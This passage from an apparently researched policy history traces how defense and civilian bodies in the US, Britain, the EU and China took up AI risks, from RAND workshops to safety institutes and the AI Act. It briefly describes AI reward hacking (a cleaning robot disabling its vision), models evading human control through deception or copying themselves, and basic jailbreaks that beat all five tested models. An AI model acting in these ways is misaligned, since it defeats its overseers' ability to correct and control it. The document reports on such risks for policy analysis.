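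Officials heard the argument when CNAS launched the paper in June 2018. The panel included a program manager from IARPA, the head of DARPA's defense sciences office and a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But joining a panel doesn't commit an agency to anything, and no one can trace a later rule or budget line to the paper.

In September 2018, CNAS (2018) illustrated the danger of accidents by comparing war to stock trading. Trading programs act so quickly that they have caused flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. Two armies whose machines react to each other at similar speed could stumble into a "flash war", with no higher authority to halt it.

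### AI and nuclear war

RAND studied the danger of escalation most carefully. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. Nuclear specialists and AI researchers attended, and the third workshop included people from the Army, the defense secretary's office and the State Department. RAND paid for the work from gifts and its own income, and no ministry ordered it, so it is evidence of what defense experts thought rather than of what the Pentagon wanted to know.

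Participants broadly agreed that AI could badly undermine nuclear stability by 2040, but disagreed on how. Geist and Lohn grouped them into "Complacents," who thought the relevant tasks were too hard for AI; "Alarmists," who wanted AI kept out of nuclear decisions altogether; and "Subversionists," who cared most about whether an enemy could trick the AI.

Geist and Lohn discussed superintelligence in a few paragraphs and then set it aside. They noted that most experts thought it neither imminent nor inevitable, but their main reason was that it would make their question trivial. A benevolent superintelligence would save humanity from nuclear war, and a malevolent one would have many other ways to kill everyone. This is a fair way to limit a paper about nuclear strategy. If other nuclear specialists reasoned the same way, it would also explain why they said so little about loss of control,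 even though they constantly think about the end of civilization.

Their central example was the mobile missile launcher. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail, because an enemy would have to find them before destroying them in a surprise attack. A country whose missiles would survive such an attack can wait in a crisis, because it could still strike back. AI might combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors well enough to track the launchers.

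Even with good tracking, a launcher is hard to destroy because it keeps moving while the warhead is in flight. RAND calculated that covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, from submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight. One or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could do the same. An attacker would therefore have to station forces close to the launchers and strike within minutes of finding them.

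A system for finding missile launchers can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because a government that believes its launchers are exposed may build more missiles, or fire them in a crisis before it loses them. Geist and Lohn thought that a system that almost worked might be worse than a perfected one, because neither side would know what it could do. They saw some hope in the fact that striking the launchers would require forces nearby, since governments could agree to keep such weapons at a distance and inspectors could check that they did.

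Their other example was an AI that advises leaders in a crisis but has no connection to the launchers. As such systems proved themselves in war games, people would start to give their advice the same weight as a human adviser's, and the workshops suggested that younger participants were more comfortable with this. But two nuclear-armed sides have never fought a nuclear war, so the system would have no real data to learn from. An enemy could also hack it, corrupt its training data or arrange forces in a pattern it had learned to classify as harmless. Geist and Lohn added that human advisers have no experience of such a war either, and that a proven system might in time make fewer mistakes than people do. Participants expected the most dangerous period to come right after each new capability arrived, before anyone understood its limits.

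Participants at the second workshop also discussed controlling AI itself. Several AI researchers suggested that some kind of control regime might be possible because only a small number of factories make advanced chips. Many other participants doubted it. At the third workshop, most participants were skeptical of arms control for AI, and many thought it would either be impossible or require measures as intrusive as interning AI researchers.

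Officers at the war colleges wrote about the same dangers. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) opens on a fictional morning in May 2024, when American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. The three were serving officers from the Air Force, the Army and the Navy, and one commanded a submarine. A National Defense University school selected the article for an award, and the university's journal published it. A year later the journal published an article by Davis (2019), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Naval Postgraduate School, on how AI could affect deterrence and surprise. The laboratory designs nuclear weapons, so Davis was writing from inside the institutions the article was about.

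Superintelligence also came up at military schools. *Singularity Race* (2022), a master's thesis at the Army Command and General Staff College, treated artificial superintelligence as a revolution in military affairs, a change that makes older ways of fighting obsolete, and, as its title suggests, as something countries might race to build. Prizes and degrees show that military schools tolerated and even rewarded work on the subject, though they do not commit the armed forces to anything. Some of these readers went on to senior jobs.

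### The "governable" principle and the National Security Commission

The Pentagon adopted its first principles for all uses of AI in February 2020. They came out of 15 months of meetings by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In October 2019 the board proposed that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its *DIB AI Principles supporting document* explains these recommendations. Defense Secretary Mark Esper accepted all five.

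Of the five principles, "governable" is the one that concerns losing control of AI. The Department of Defense says that engineers must give AI systems the ability to avoid unintended consequences, and that people must be able "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* notes that no other principle addresses unintended and possibly lethal action by a machine. The principle also covers more than the 2012 directive, which applied only to weapons, so software that sorts intelligence or plans supplies must have an off switch too.

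The final wording is milder than the advisers' draft. The board had wanted operators or the system itself to be able to shut down AI that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Esper's version leaves out the word "escalatory", the only reference to the danger of machines drawing countries into war. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. That may well be true, and "unintended behavior" is broad enough to include escalation, but an engineer reading the final text would have no particular reason to test for it.

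An off switch also protects people only if they notice the bad behavior in time and the system does not interfere. The principle sets a goal without specifying a method. The 2023 directive gave it some force by incorporating it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the temporary commission that Congress had created in the 2019 law, published its final report in March 2021. Schmidt was again the chair, and the members included other technology executives. In a section called *AI in Context*, the commissioners wrote that even the most capable systems lacked common-sense reasoning and differed fundamentally from human intelligence, and they looked forward to a future in which AI "empowers humanity". They were most concerned that China might overtake the United States, and they wanted the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025.

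Because they took escalation seriously, the commissioners recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that those two countries would comply. The recommendation on nuclear weapons had visible results. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use them, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control such decisions. Concern about losing control to a superintelligent machine played almost no part in these recommendations or commitments.

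Some defense specialists thought that talk of a race was itself dangerous. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that no AI arms race existed, but that competitors who believed in one might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. A commission that told Congress the United States was losing to China could therefore make accidents more likely, even while recommending safeguards against them.

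### Existential risk in official forecasts

*Global Trends 2040* contains the clearest early mention of AI as an existential risk in an American government document. The National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that advises on long-term questions, published it in spring 2021. In a short passage on existential risks, the council listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It wrote that such events were unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but that governments could gain some resilience by working out the risks in advance.

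This is a brief passage in a long report about population, climate, economics and great-power rivalry. The council publishes the report every four years to help incoming administrations think ahead, and it does not recommend policy. On the scale of engagement, the passage counts as a mention. Still, an official body listed runaway AI next to nuclear war in 2021, four years after JASON had called such fears uninformed and before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

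Britain's Ministry of Defence published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy in June 2022. The ministry wrote it on its own initiative, and its main aim was to become an effective user of AI for a force of its size. The strategy promised to maintain human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons "at all times", however the country used AI in its strategic systems. The United States made a similar promise a few months later. A companion policy to the British strategy set out ethical principles, including reliability and human responsibility.

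By 2024 so many people were talking about AI risk that defense analysts faced a different problem. In *Catalyzing Crisis*, a June 2024 paper from the think tank CNAS, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers complained that public debate had split between present harms, such as discrimination, and the distant prospect of extinction, and so neglected catastrophes that could happen sooner. They proposed judging the danger by four things: what new abilities AI offers, how hard it is to make the technology safe, what happens when people build it into complicated systems such as military command, and the conditions under which companies and governments develop it. An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen can kill on a vast scale without being superintelligent, and so can a faulty system in a nuclear command center. The paper was CNAS's own work, and by then civilian governments had begun opening institutes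 to test for some of the same dangers.

### From The Hague to Geneva

Diplomats took up military AI as a subject in its own right in February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on its responsible use in The Hague. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported a non-binding call to action that asked countries to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. It did not prohibit any weapons. The hosts did not invite Russia.

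On the summit's second day, the State Department announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which took much of its content from Pentagon policy. Governments that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, to test systems throughout their life, and to be able to shut down a system that shows unintended behavior. The last commitment repeats the Pentagon's "governable" principle almost word for word. The declaration turned a rule the Pentagon had made for itself into a voluntary standard for other armed forces.

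The first version of the declaration also asked governments to keep human control over every action critical to a decision on nuclear weapons. The final text, which the State Department issued in November 2023, omitted that clause. More than forty other governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of the month. The omission may have made it easier for some of them to join, but the clause was the provision that dealt most directly with a catastrophe.

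The oldest talks, and the only ones meant to produce common rules for every major military power, take place in Geneva under the UN convention on inhumane weapons. In 2019, governments there agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. Any country can block a text because the convention works by consensus. In November 2023, the members told an expert group to work out the elements of an instrument and report to a review conference in 2026, but did not decide what kind of instrument it would be. On November 21, 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had argued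 for a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

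## What did civilian departments do from 2016 onward?

In 2016, civilian officials at the White House ran an inquiry into AI. They concluded in October that superintelligence was too distant a worry to have much effect on policy. JASON, a group of outside advisers studying AI for the Pentagon at the same time, gave a similar judgment three months later. In 2023, civilian ministries in London and Washington were hiring researchers to test whether AI models could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control.

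### The White House inquiry of 2016

OSTP, the president's science office, ran the inquiry through a subcommittee that it chaired jointly with the Commerce Department. The subcommittee had civilian leaders, but the resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and ODNI among the subcommittee's twenty member departments and agencies.

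Security officials also played a large part in the workshop on safety and control that OSTP and Carnegie Mellon University held on June 28. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), three of the four speakers on the first panel came from DARPA, IARPA and the National Security Council. The IARPA speaker was Jason Matheny, for whom Allen and Chan wrote their study of AI and national security the following year. This civilian event therefore drew on some of the same people as the defense and intelligence studies.

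The organizers' motive was also similar to the Defense Science Board's. CPS-VO's *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop* (2016) explains that many practitioners thought safety and control were becoming more important to AI adoption than improvements in the AI itself.

Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later the head of the AI company Anthropic, presented a new paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The council reprinted the paper's list of five problems, which uses a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. People cannot check everything it throws away, so it has to behave well with only occasional supervision. It should try out ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and habits it learned on factory floors might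 be dangerous in an office. A cleaning robot that disables its vision is harmless, but people could lose control of a much more capable system that defeated the purpose of its instructions in the same way.

The council wrote that developers should not deploy a system unless they have "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable. The standard was strict, but no agency was responsible for enforcing it for AI in general.

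The council saw a "broad chasm" between existing programs and general AI, which it did not expect for at least decades. It described the intelligence explosion that Good predicted in 1965 and acknowledged that, in the worst version, people might lose control of their destiny or die out. But it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy."

It argued that the government did not need to decide whether the fears were justified, because the best response was almost exactly the same either way. That response was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term ones.

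That was a reasonable position in 2016, when no company had a model that anyone would have thought of licensing. But the argument fails once there is a measure that makes sense only if the danger is real. A later president, for example, ordered companies to report their largest training runs. This does little for privacy or road safety, and is worth the trouble mainly if very capable models might be dangerous in themselves.

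The council asked researchers how officials could tell that general AI was approaching. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes the three signs they gave: a single system handling a wider range of loosely defined tasks, one method replacing several specialized ones, or researchers solving a specific technical problem, such as transferring what a machine learns in one field to another. Large language models later brought progress on all three, so the council had identified useful warning signs, though it expected them to be far off.

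The council's confidence about timing is harder to defend. In the cover letter, two senior White House officials called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. Yet the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The council warned that such predictions were highly uncertain, but that uncertainty is also a reason to doubt a confident forecast that human-level AI will arrive late.

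MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how to control advanced AI, nevertheless called the result "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended research. In an interview that autumn, President Obama said it was somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence, but that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. The defense and intelligence agencies therefore had the president's guidance to give the distant danger a low priority.

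The public comments that OSTP received did not divide neatly between defense and civilian interests. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, a large defense contractor, wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences." Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding of what AI is. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, thought most researchers were skeptical of superintelligence but asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions where people could not keep up.

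### A research plan with a section on self-improving machines

The research plan that accompanied the report took the long-term problem more seriously. In NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which comes from the federal program for coordinating computing research, a short passage deals with AI that rewrites its own software. It calls for research on four kinds of safeguard:

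- software that monitors whether a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system can infer what its users want
- sets of values that a system provably cannot change when it modifies itself

All four are about loss of control, and none is specific to weapons. The last is extremely demanding because it would require a mathematical proof about a program that does not exist yet. Still, as a public statement of what the government should study, the passage went further than JASON did.

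The plan names four sources of danger in AI systems: complicated surroundings, emergent behavior, badly specified goals and the unpredictability of human users. NITRD took this list from a March 2015 Pentagon presentation on autonomy, so the idea that a machine might faithfully pursue the wrong goal appeared in a defense engineering document before civilian planners adopted it.

The plan was a framework for federal investment and had no dedicated budget for long-term safety. On the scale of engagement, the White House work counts as a commissioned study and a recommendation for research.

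### Britain's strategy of 2021

Britain's civilian government addressed AGI more directly. Its *National AI Strategy*, which the Office for Artificial Intelligence published in September 2021, stated that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A non-aligned system has goals that differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. Britain's *Defence AI Strategy* followed nine months later.

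The passage is about a page long, in a document mostly about skills, investment and making Britain attractive to AI companies. The government made three commitments alongside it. The Office for AI would coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term risks and check whether officials had enough technical expertise to make one. The government would also monitor AI progress more closely, and would work with national security, defense and leading researchers "to understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks."

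The last commitment fits poorly with any account in which one side of government discovers the danger and the other ignores it. A civilian office wrote the strategy and included AGI in it, but expected defense and security officials to help. The strategy also promised that central government would work with the security agencies to treat AI as a "top-level security issue."

The promise to check expertise had little visible effect at first. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of a new government AI taskforce in June 2023, he found that the science ministry employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier models. The 2021 strategy is good evidence that someone in the civilian government had thought about AGI early, but weaker evidence that the government had prepared for it.

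### Congress gives the task to homeland security

In the United States, Congress made a civilian department responsible for studying threats to civilization. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* in June 2022. They proposed an interagency committee to assess such threats and, according to *Senate Report 117-254*, to judge whether the government's continuity plans would survive them. The committee would also plan how to meet the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would lead a national exercise to test the plan.

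Congress passed a revised version in December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization law. Congress often adds unrelated measures to that law because it passes every year, so the word "defense" in its title is little evidence of who cared about the subject. The final text, in the U.S. Code, requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA to coordinate the assessment. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization. AI falls under a broader category of emerging technologies.

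The secretary had one year to report to Congress and must report again every ten years, according to FindLaw (2024). The report must include experts' estimates of the chance of global catastrophe and of human extinction. It goes to four committees, including two that oversee the armed forces. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes much better than AI, whose abilities can change greatly in one year.

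Homeland Security gave the analysis to a research center that RAND operates for it. The RAND (2024) assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It came out at the end of October 2024, ten months after the secretary's deadline. *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), in RAND's newsletter, reports that the researchers found the overall risk had been rising.

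They considered AI one of the growing hazards. They treated it largely as something that could make other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, more likely or more severe, but they also considered the possibility that people would lose the power to direct their own future. AI was particularly hard to assess because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, whereas astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date eruptions.

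A civilian department commissioned the assessment because Congress required it to, and hired an institution best known for defense work to do it.

### The Gladstone report

In November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the State Department commissioned a much more alarming study. Its bureau for international security and nonproliferation hired Gladstone AI, a small company that had briefed government officials on AI. The contract was worth $250,000, according to Time magazine, which published the first account of the report in March 2024.

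The State Department is civilian under the definition used here, but the bureau normally works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Mark Beall, who wrote the report with two others, had worked on strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

Gladstone's team spoke to more than 200 people over about a year, including government officials, outside experts and employees of the leading AI companies. It focused on two dangers, which it called weaponization and loss of control. The team argued that competition gives companies a reason to put speed ahead of safety and security. It compared AI's possible effect on global stability to that of the introduction of nuclear weapons.

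Its recommendations went far beyond anything JASON or the 2016 White House council had considered. Under them, Congress would create a new agency to regulate frontier AI and would forbid companies to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. The agency would choose this limit, perhaps just above what companies had used for the best models of early 2024. Below the limit, companies would need permission to train and release the more capable models. The team also proposed tighter controls on advanced chips, more money for safety research, and an urgent look at outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run them.

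Many of the company employees interviewed spoke anonymously, which probably made them more candid, but readers can't check how representative they were. Employees worried about their company also have more reason to talk to investigators. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders were frightened, but much poorer evidence of how likely a catastrophe was.

A fixed limit on computing power allows more and more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Lowering the limit to compensate would bring more companies and universities under the rule. Supporters of open models also objected that a ban on publishing weights would leave a few large companies in control of the technology.

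Gregory Allen, by then at the think tank CSIS, told Time that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit. Allen had co-written the 2017 Belfer study that recommended dedicated safety organizations, so he was concerned about the danger himself. As he predicted, Congress did not impose the limit. The report opens with a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the State Department or the US government.

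### Britain builds a testing body

The first government team to test frontier models for catastrophic dangers grew out of the taskforce that Hogarth led. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, placed it in the science ministry and later named it the Frontier AI Taskforce. The sum was large for AI safety, although at first the taskforce was also responsible for helping Britain develop and use AI.

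Security officials had considerable influence. Of the seven people on the advisory board Hogarth announced in September 2023, three held senior security posts: the director of GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence and defense, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, a specialist in making AI systems do what people intend. The technical staff came mostly from AI companies and universities.

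The mix made practical sense. Researchers from AI companies knew how to get a model to reveal its abilities, but few of them knew which steps in making a biological weapon were hard, and much of that knowledge was secret. The science ministry could hire these researchers, and the security agencies could tell them what to look for.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It focused on misuse and loss of control of frontier models, whereas the summit in The Hague nine months earlier had dealt with military AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether deliberately or not. The declaration created no legal duties, but several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak also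 turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published results for five unnamed models. Several could answer chemistry and biology questions about as well as someone with a doctorate. They solved simple hacking exercises meant for secondary school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two could do short computer tasks on their own, but none could plan and complete longer ones. Basic attempts to get around the models' safeguards worked on all five.

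The models tested were far less capable than those of late 2026, but the failure of their safeguards mattered even then, because it meant that a model's refusal to answer dangerous questions gave little protection against a determined user. The institute could report this to the company but had no power to stop the release.

### The American institute

At Bletchley, the Biden administration announced an AI safety institute within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, less than a tenth of Britain's initial funding for its taskforce. Christiano, the adviser to the British taskforce, became the US institute's head of AI safety. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Over the next few months, it and the British institute jointly tested one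 model from each company.

The Biden administration also made this civilian body the security agencies' link to the industry. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden designated it the government's main point of contact for voluntary safety tests of frontier models. A month later the institute began chairing a task force on AI and national security, with members from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Nuclear experts at the Energy Department and hackers at the NSA still did specialized work that NIST could not do.

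Officials could have put the Pentagon in charge of coordinating tests for some of the gravest military dangers, but they gave the job to a small civilian office with little money and no regulatory authority. Their choice probably reflected the companies' preferences as well as the government's, because a firm with customers around the world may find it easier to share an unreleased model with a standards agency than with a military.

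### New names in 2025

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February, Britain's science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute at the time of the Munich Security Conference. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

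The new name changed the institute's work less than it might seem, since it had tested for weapons and hacking abilities from the start and kept studying loss of control. In late 2026 the institute is still part of the science ministry, though its name and partnerships place it closer to the security agencies than the taskforce was in 2023.

The American change was sharper. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the NIST body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and criticized the use of national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued working on hacking, biological and chemical dangers. It also gained a stronger duty to examine foreign AI. That September it published a comparison in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American ones and were easier to hijack.

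After the renaming, the testing center remained a civilian body outside the Pentagon, and companies could still refuse to cooperate without breaking its rules. Its priorities now include helping American companies compete, though its tests of rivals' models may still reveal dangers common to all models.

### Rules that bind companies

The United States briefly had a binding rule that companies report on their most powerful models. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to impose it. The rule applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm.

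The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." Loss of control thus entered a binding American rule through a civilian department. But the legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

The rule required companies to report information but did not let officials forbid anything. Few if any models had reached the general threshold when Biden signed the order. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because they don't need Congress to do either. President Trump revoked this one on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it took effect.

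The European Union took longer and produced something more durable. In April 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, which would regulate AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants would face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses. *A law for foundation models* suggests this was because such models were still niche when officials prepared the law around 2019 and 2020, and because the officials followed an approach to product safety that had worked well for toasters and toys.

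Uuk (2026) argues in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that people saw the gap in the draft AI Act's coverage of general-purpose systems before ChatGPT, which is often credited with exposing it. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and others pointed it out in August 2021. That November, the Slovenian presidency of the EU's Council, where national governments negotiate, suggested treating these systems separately. Member states agreed on some duties for them in late 2022, the European Parliament added stricter ones in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December. Uuk helped shape these provisions and has an interest in defending them, but the dates support the argument. Uuk also concedes that ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore."

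The final act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some documentation duties and sets much stricter rules for models with "systemic risk." It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must test them (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent," and models that copy themselves. Recitals are not binding, but they guide how the act's binding articles are interpreted.

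The act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It can therefore cover a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public, but not a weapon that an army builds with the same technology.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Next Web reported that an AI incident in July 2026, shortly before the office received these powers, involved two of the four systemic risks that the Commission has singled out. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers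 must address. Companies whose models were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office had more than 125 employees in July 2026, according to Uuk, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. Its staff is large compared with those of the early testing institutes, but only some of them work on frontier models. In a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the group Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

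## Who was first, and is the order the same in other countries?

In the United States and Britain, defense bodies were first to deal with accidents in weapons, and civilian departments were first to deal with loss of control. The two sides were closer on escalation and misuse. The table lists the earliest clear public step in either country at each of the five levels of engagement. It labels steps by intelligence agencies, because those agencies belong to neither side.

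| Risk and side | Mention | Commissioned study | Funded research | Standing office | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accidents: defense** | 1985, US missile-defense software panel | 1985, same panel | 2006, US Army work on robot ethics | 2023, US working group on autonomous weapons | 2012, US Directive 3000.09 |
| **Accidents: civilian** | 2014, diplomats in UN talks | None known | None known | None known | None; the US declaration of 2023 is voluntary |
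| **Escalation: defense** | 1984, DARPA's director to the Senate | 1985, software panel, in part | None known | None known | None; British and US pledges on nuclear weapons, 2022 |
| **Escalation: civilian** | 1984, president's science adviser, same hearing | 2022, US assessment of global catastrophes (published 2024) | None known | None known | None known |
| **Misuse: defense** | 2012, US directive | September 2017, US Army study (intelligence: July 2017, Belfer study) | Intelligence: 2019, IARPA's TrojAI | 2026, Pentagon's AI futures committee (intelligence: September 2023, NSA center) | 2012, US directive's rules against hacking of weapons |
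| **Misuse: civilian** | 2021, British AI strategy | 2022, US State Department's Gladstone report | April 2023, British taskforce | November 2023, British institute | October 2023, US reporting rule, revoked 2025 |
| **Loss of control: defense** | March 2015, Pentagon presentation on autonomy | January 2017, JASON | None aimed at it | 2026, Pentagon's AI futures committee | None aimed at it |
| **Loss of control: civilian** | June 2016, White House workshop | October 2016, White House report | April 2023, British taskforce | November 2023, British institute | October 2023, US reporting rule, revoked 2025 |

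Defense establishments led at every level on weapons accidents. The Pentagon's directive was already in force when diplomats began their talks on autonomous weapons. Civilian departments did very little, but hardly any of them own weapons, so their inaction is weak evidence that they were indifferent.

Defense and civilian officials were nearly tied in recognizing the risk that machines could draw countries into a war. DARPA's director and the president's science adviser acknowledged it at the same Senate hearing in 1984. Defense ministries went a little further in 2022, when they pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Neither side has a public office whose main job is to prevent this kind of escalation, which is surprising given how long officials have discussed it.

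The intelligence agencies and the Army commissioned studies of AI misuse about five years before the State Department did. Civilian bodies then moved faster on frontier models. The NSA did announce its AI Security Center about five weeks before Britain made its testing institute permanent, but the center mainly protects AI systems from attackers, while the British institute tests whether a model could help an attacker.

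Civilian departments were the first to address loss of control over AI, except for one earlier defense presentation that listed badly specified goals among the sources of danger in autonomous systems. The White House published its report three months before JASON's study, and both played down the danger. The more important difference came later, when Britain had a permanent civilian office working on the problem more than two years before the deadline for the Pentagon's committee.

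The common claim that defense establishments engaged first is therefore right about dangerous weapons but wrong about machines that escape human control. It also applies mostly to the United States. Nearly all the early defense entries in the table are American, and Britain's civilian government wrote about AGI nine months before its defense ministry published an AI strategy.

Several of the gaps are too small to mean much. The White House workshop on AI safety and the Office of Net Assessment's summer study of AI took place about a month apart in 2016, a difference that scheduling alone could explain. The gaps between the 2012 directive and any civilian rule on AI, and between the testing institutes of 2023 and the Pentagon committee of 2026, are much harder to attribute to chance.

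### Volume, secrecy and language

Defense ministries commission many studies, on almost everything that might affect a future war. If a defense ministry commissions ten forward-looking studies for every one that a science ministry commissions, and each study is equally likely to touch on dangerous AI, the first to do so will come from the defense ministry about ten times in eleven, even if its officials are no more worried than anyone else.

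Defense establishments publish more than civilian departments, which weakens the case that they took an early interest in misuse, since that case rests largely on studies. It weakens the finding on accidents much less, because a deputy secretary of defense signs few directives and has to defend each one inside the department. Volume also cannot explain why civilian departments led on loss of control. If anything, their lead is more impressive because they had fewer chances to be first.

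Secrecy could bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because a government can hide a study for decades. If the Pentagon had done a classified study of AGI in 2014, that study would change the loss-of-control row, and outsiders could not know about it. The civilian lead in studies of that risk is therefore the least certain result in the table. The later columns are more certain because a government cannot secretly require companies to report their training runs, and a testing institute is hard to hide when it has to approach companies and recruit staff.

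The third problem is language. American agencies publish a lot in English, which researchers who read English can easily find. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, points out that Chinese defense specialists have written thousands of commentaries, reports and articles on AI in war, and that English-speaking experts have examined few of them. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, urged the US government to pay for large-scale translation because this gap led to a poor understanding of Chinese trends.

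Reading the Chinese texts solves only part of the problem, because authors who openly criticize the Chinese military may damage their careers, and censors can remove whole publications. Bresnick therefore treated an author's recommendation that China develop some ability as a sign that the author thought China lacked it. This approach is sensible, though it could mistake routine advice for criticism.

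### China: officers write, civilians test

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defined an "AI weapon" in its official dictionary in 2011, a year before the Pentagon's directive, as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. The definition did not restrict the use of such weapons, and Kania found no known Chinese counterpart to the directive by 2020 and no public policy on how the PLA tests them. Only a limited number of Chinese military scientists were paying attention to the risks, although the PLA's Academy of Military Science held a conference on the legal questions in September 2019.

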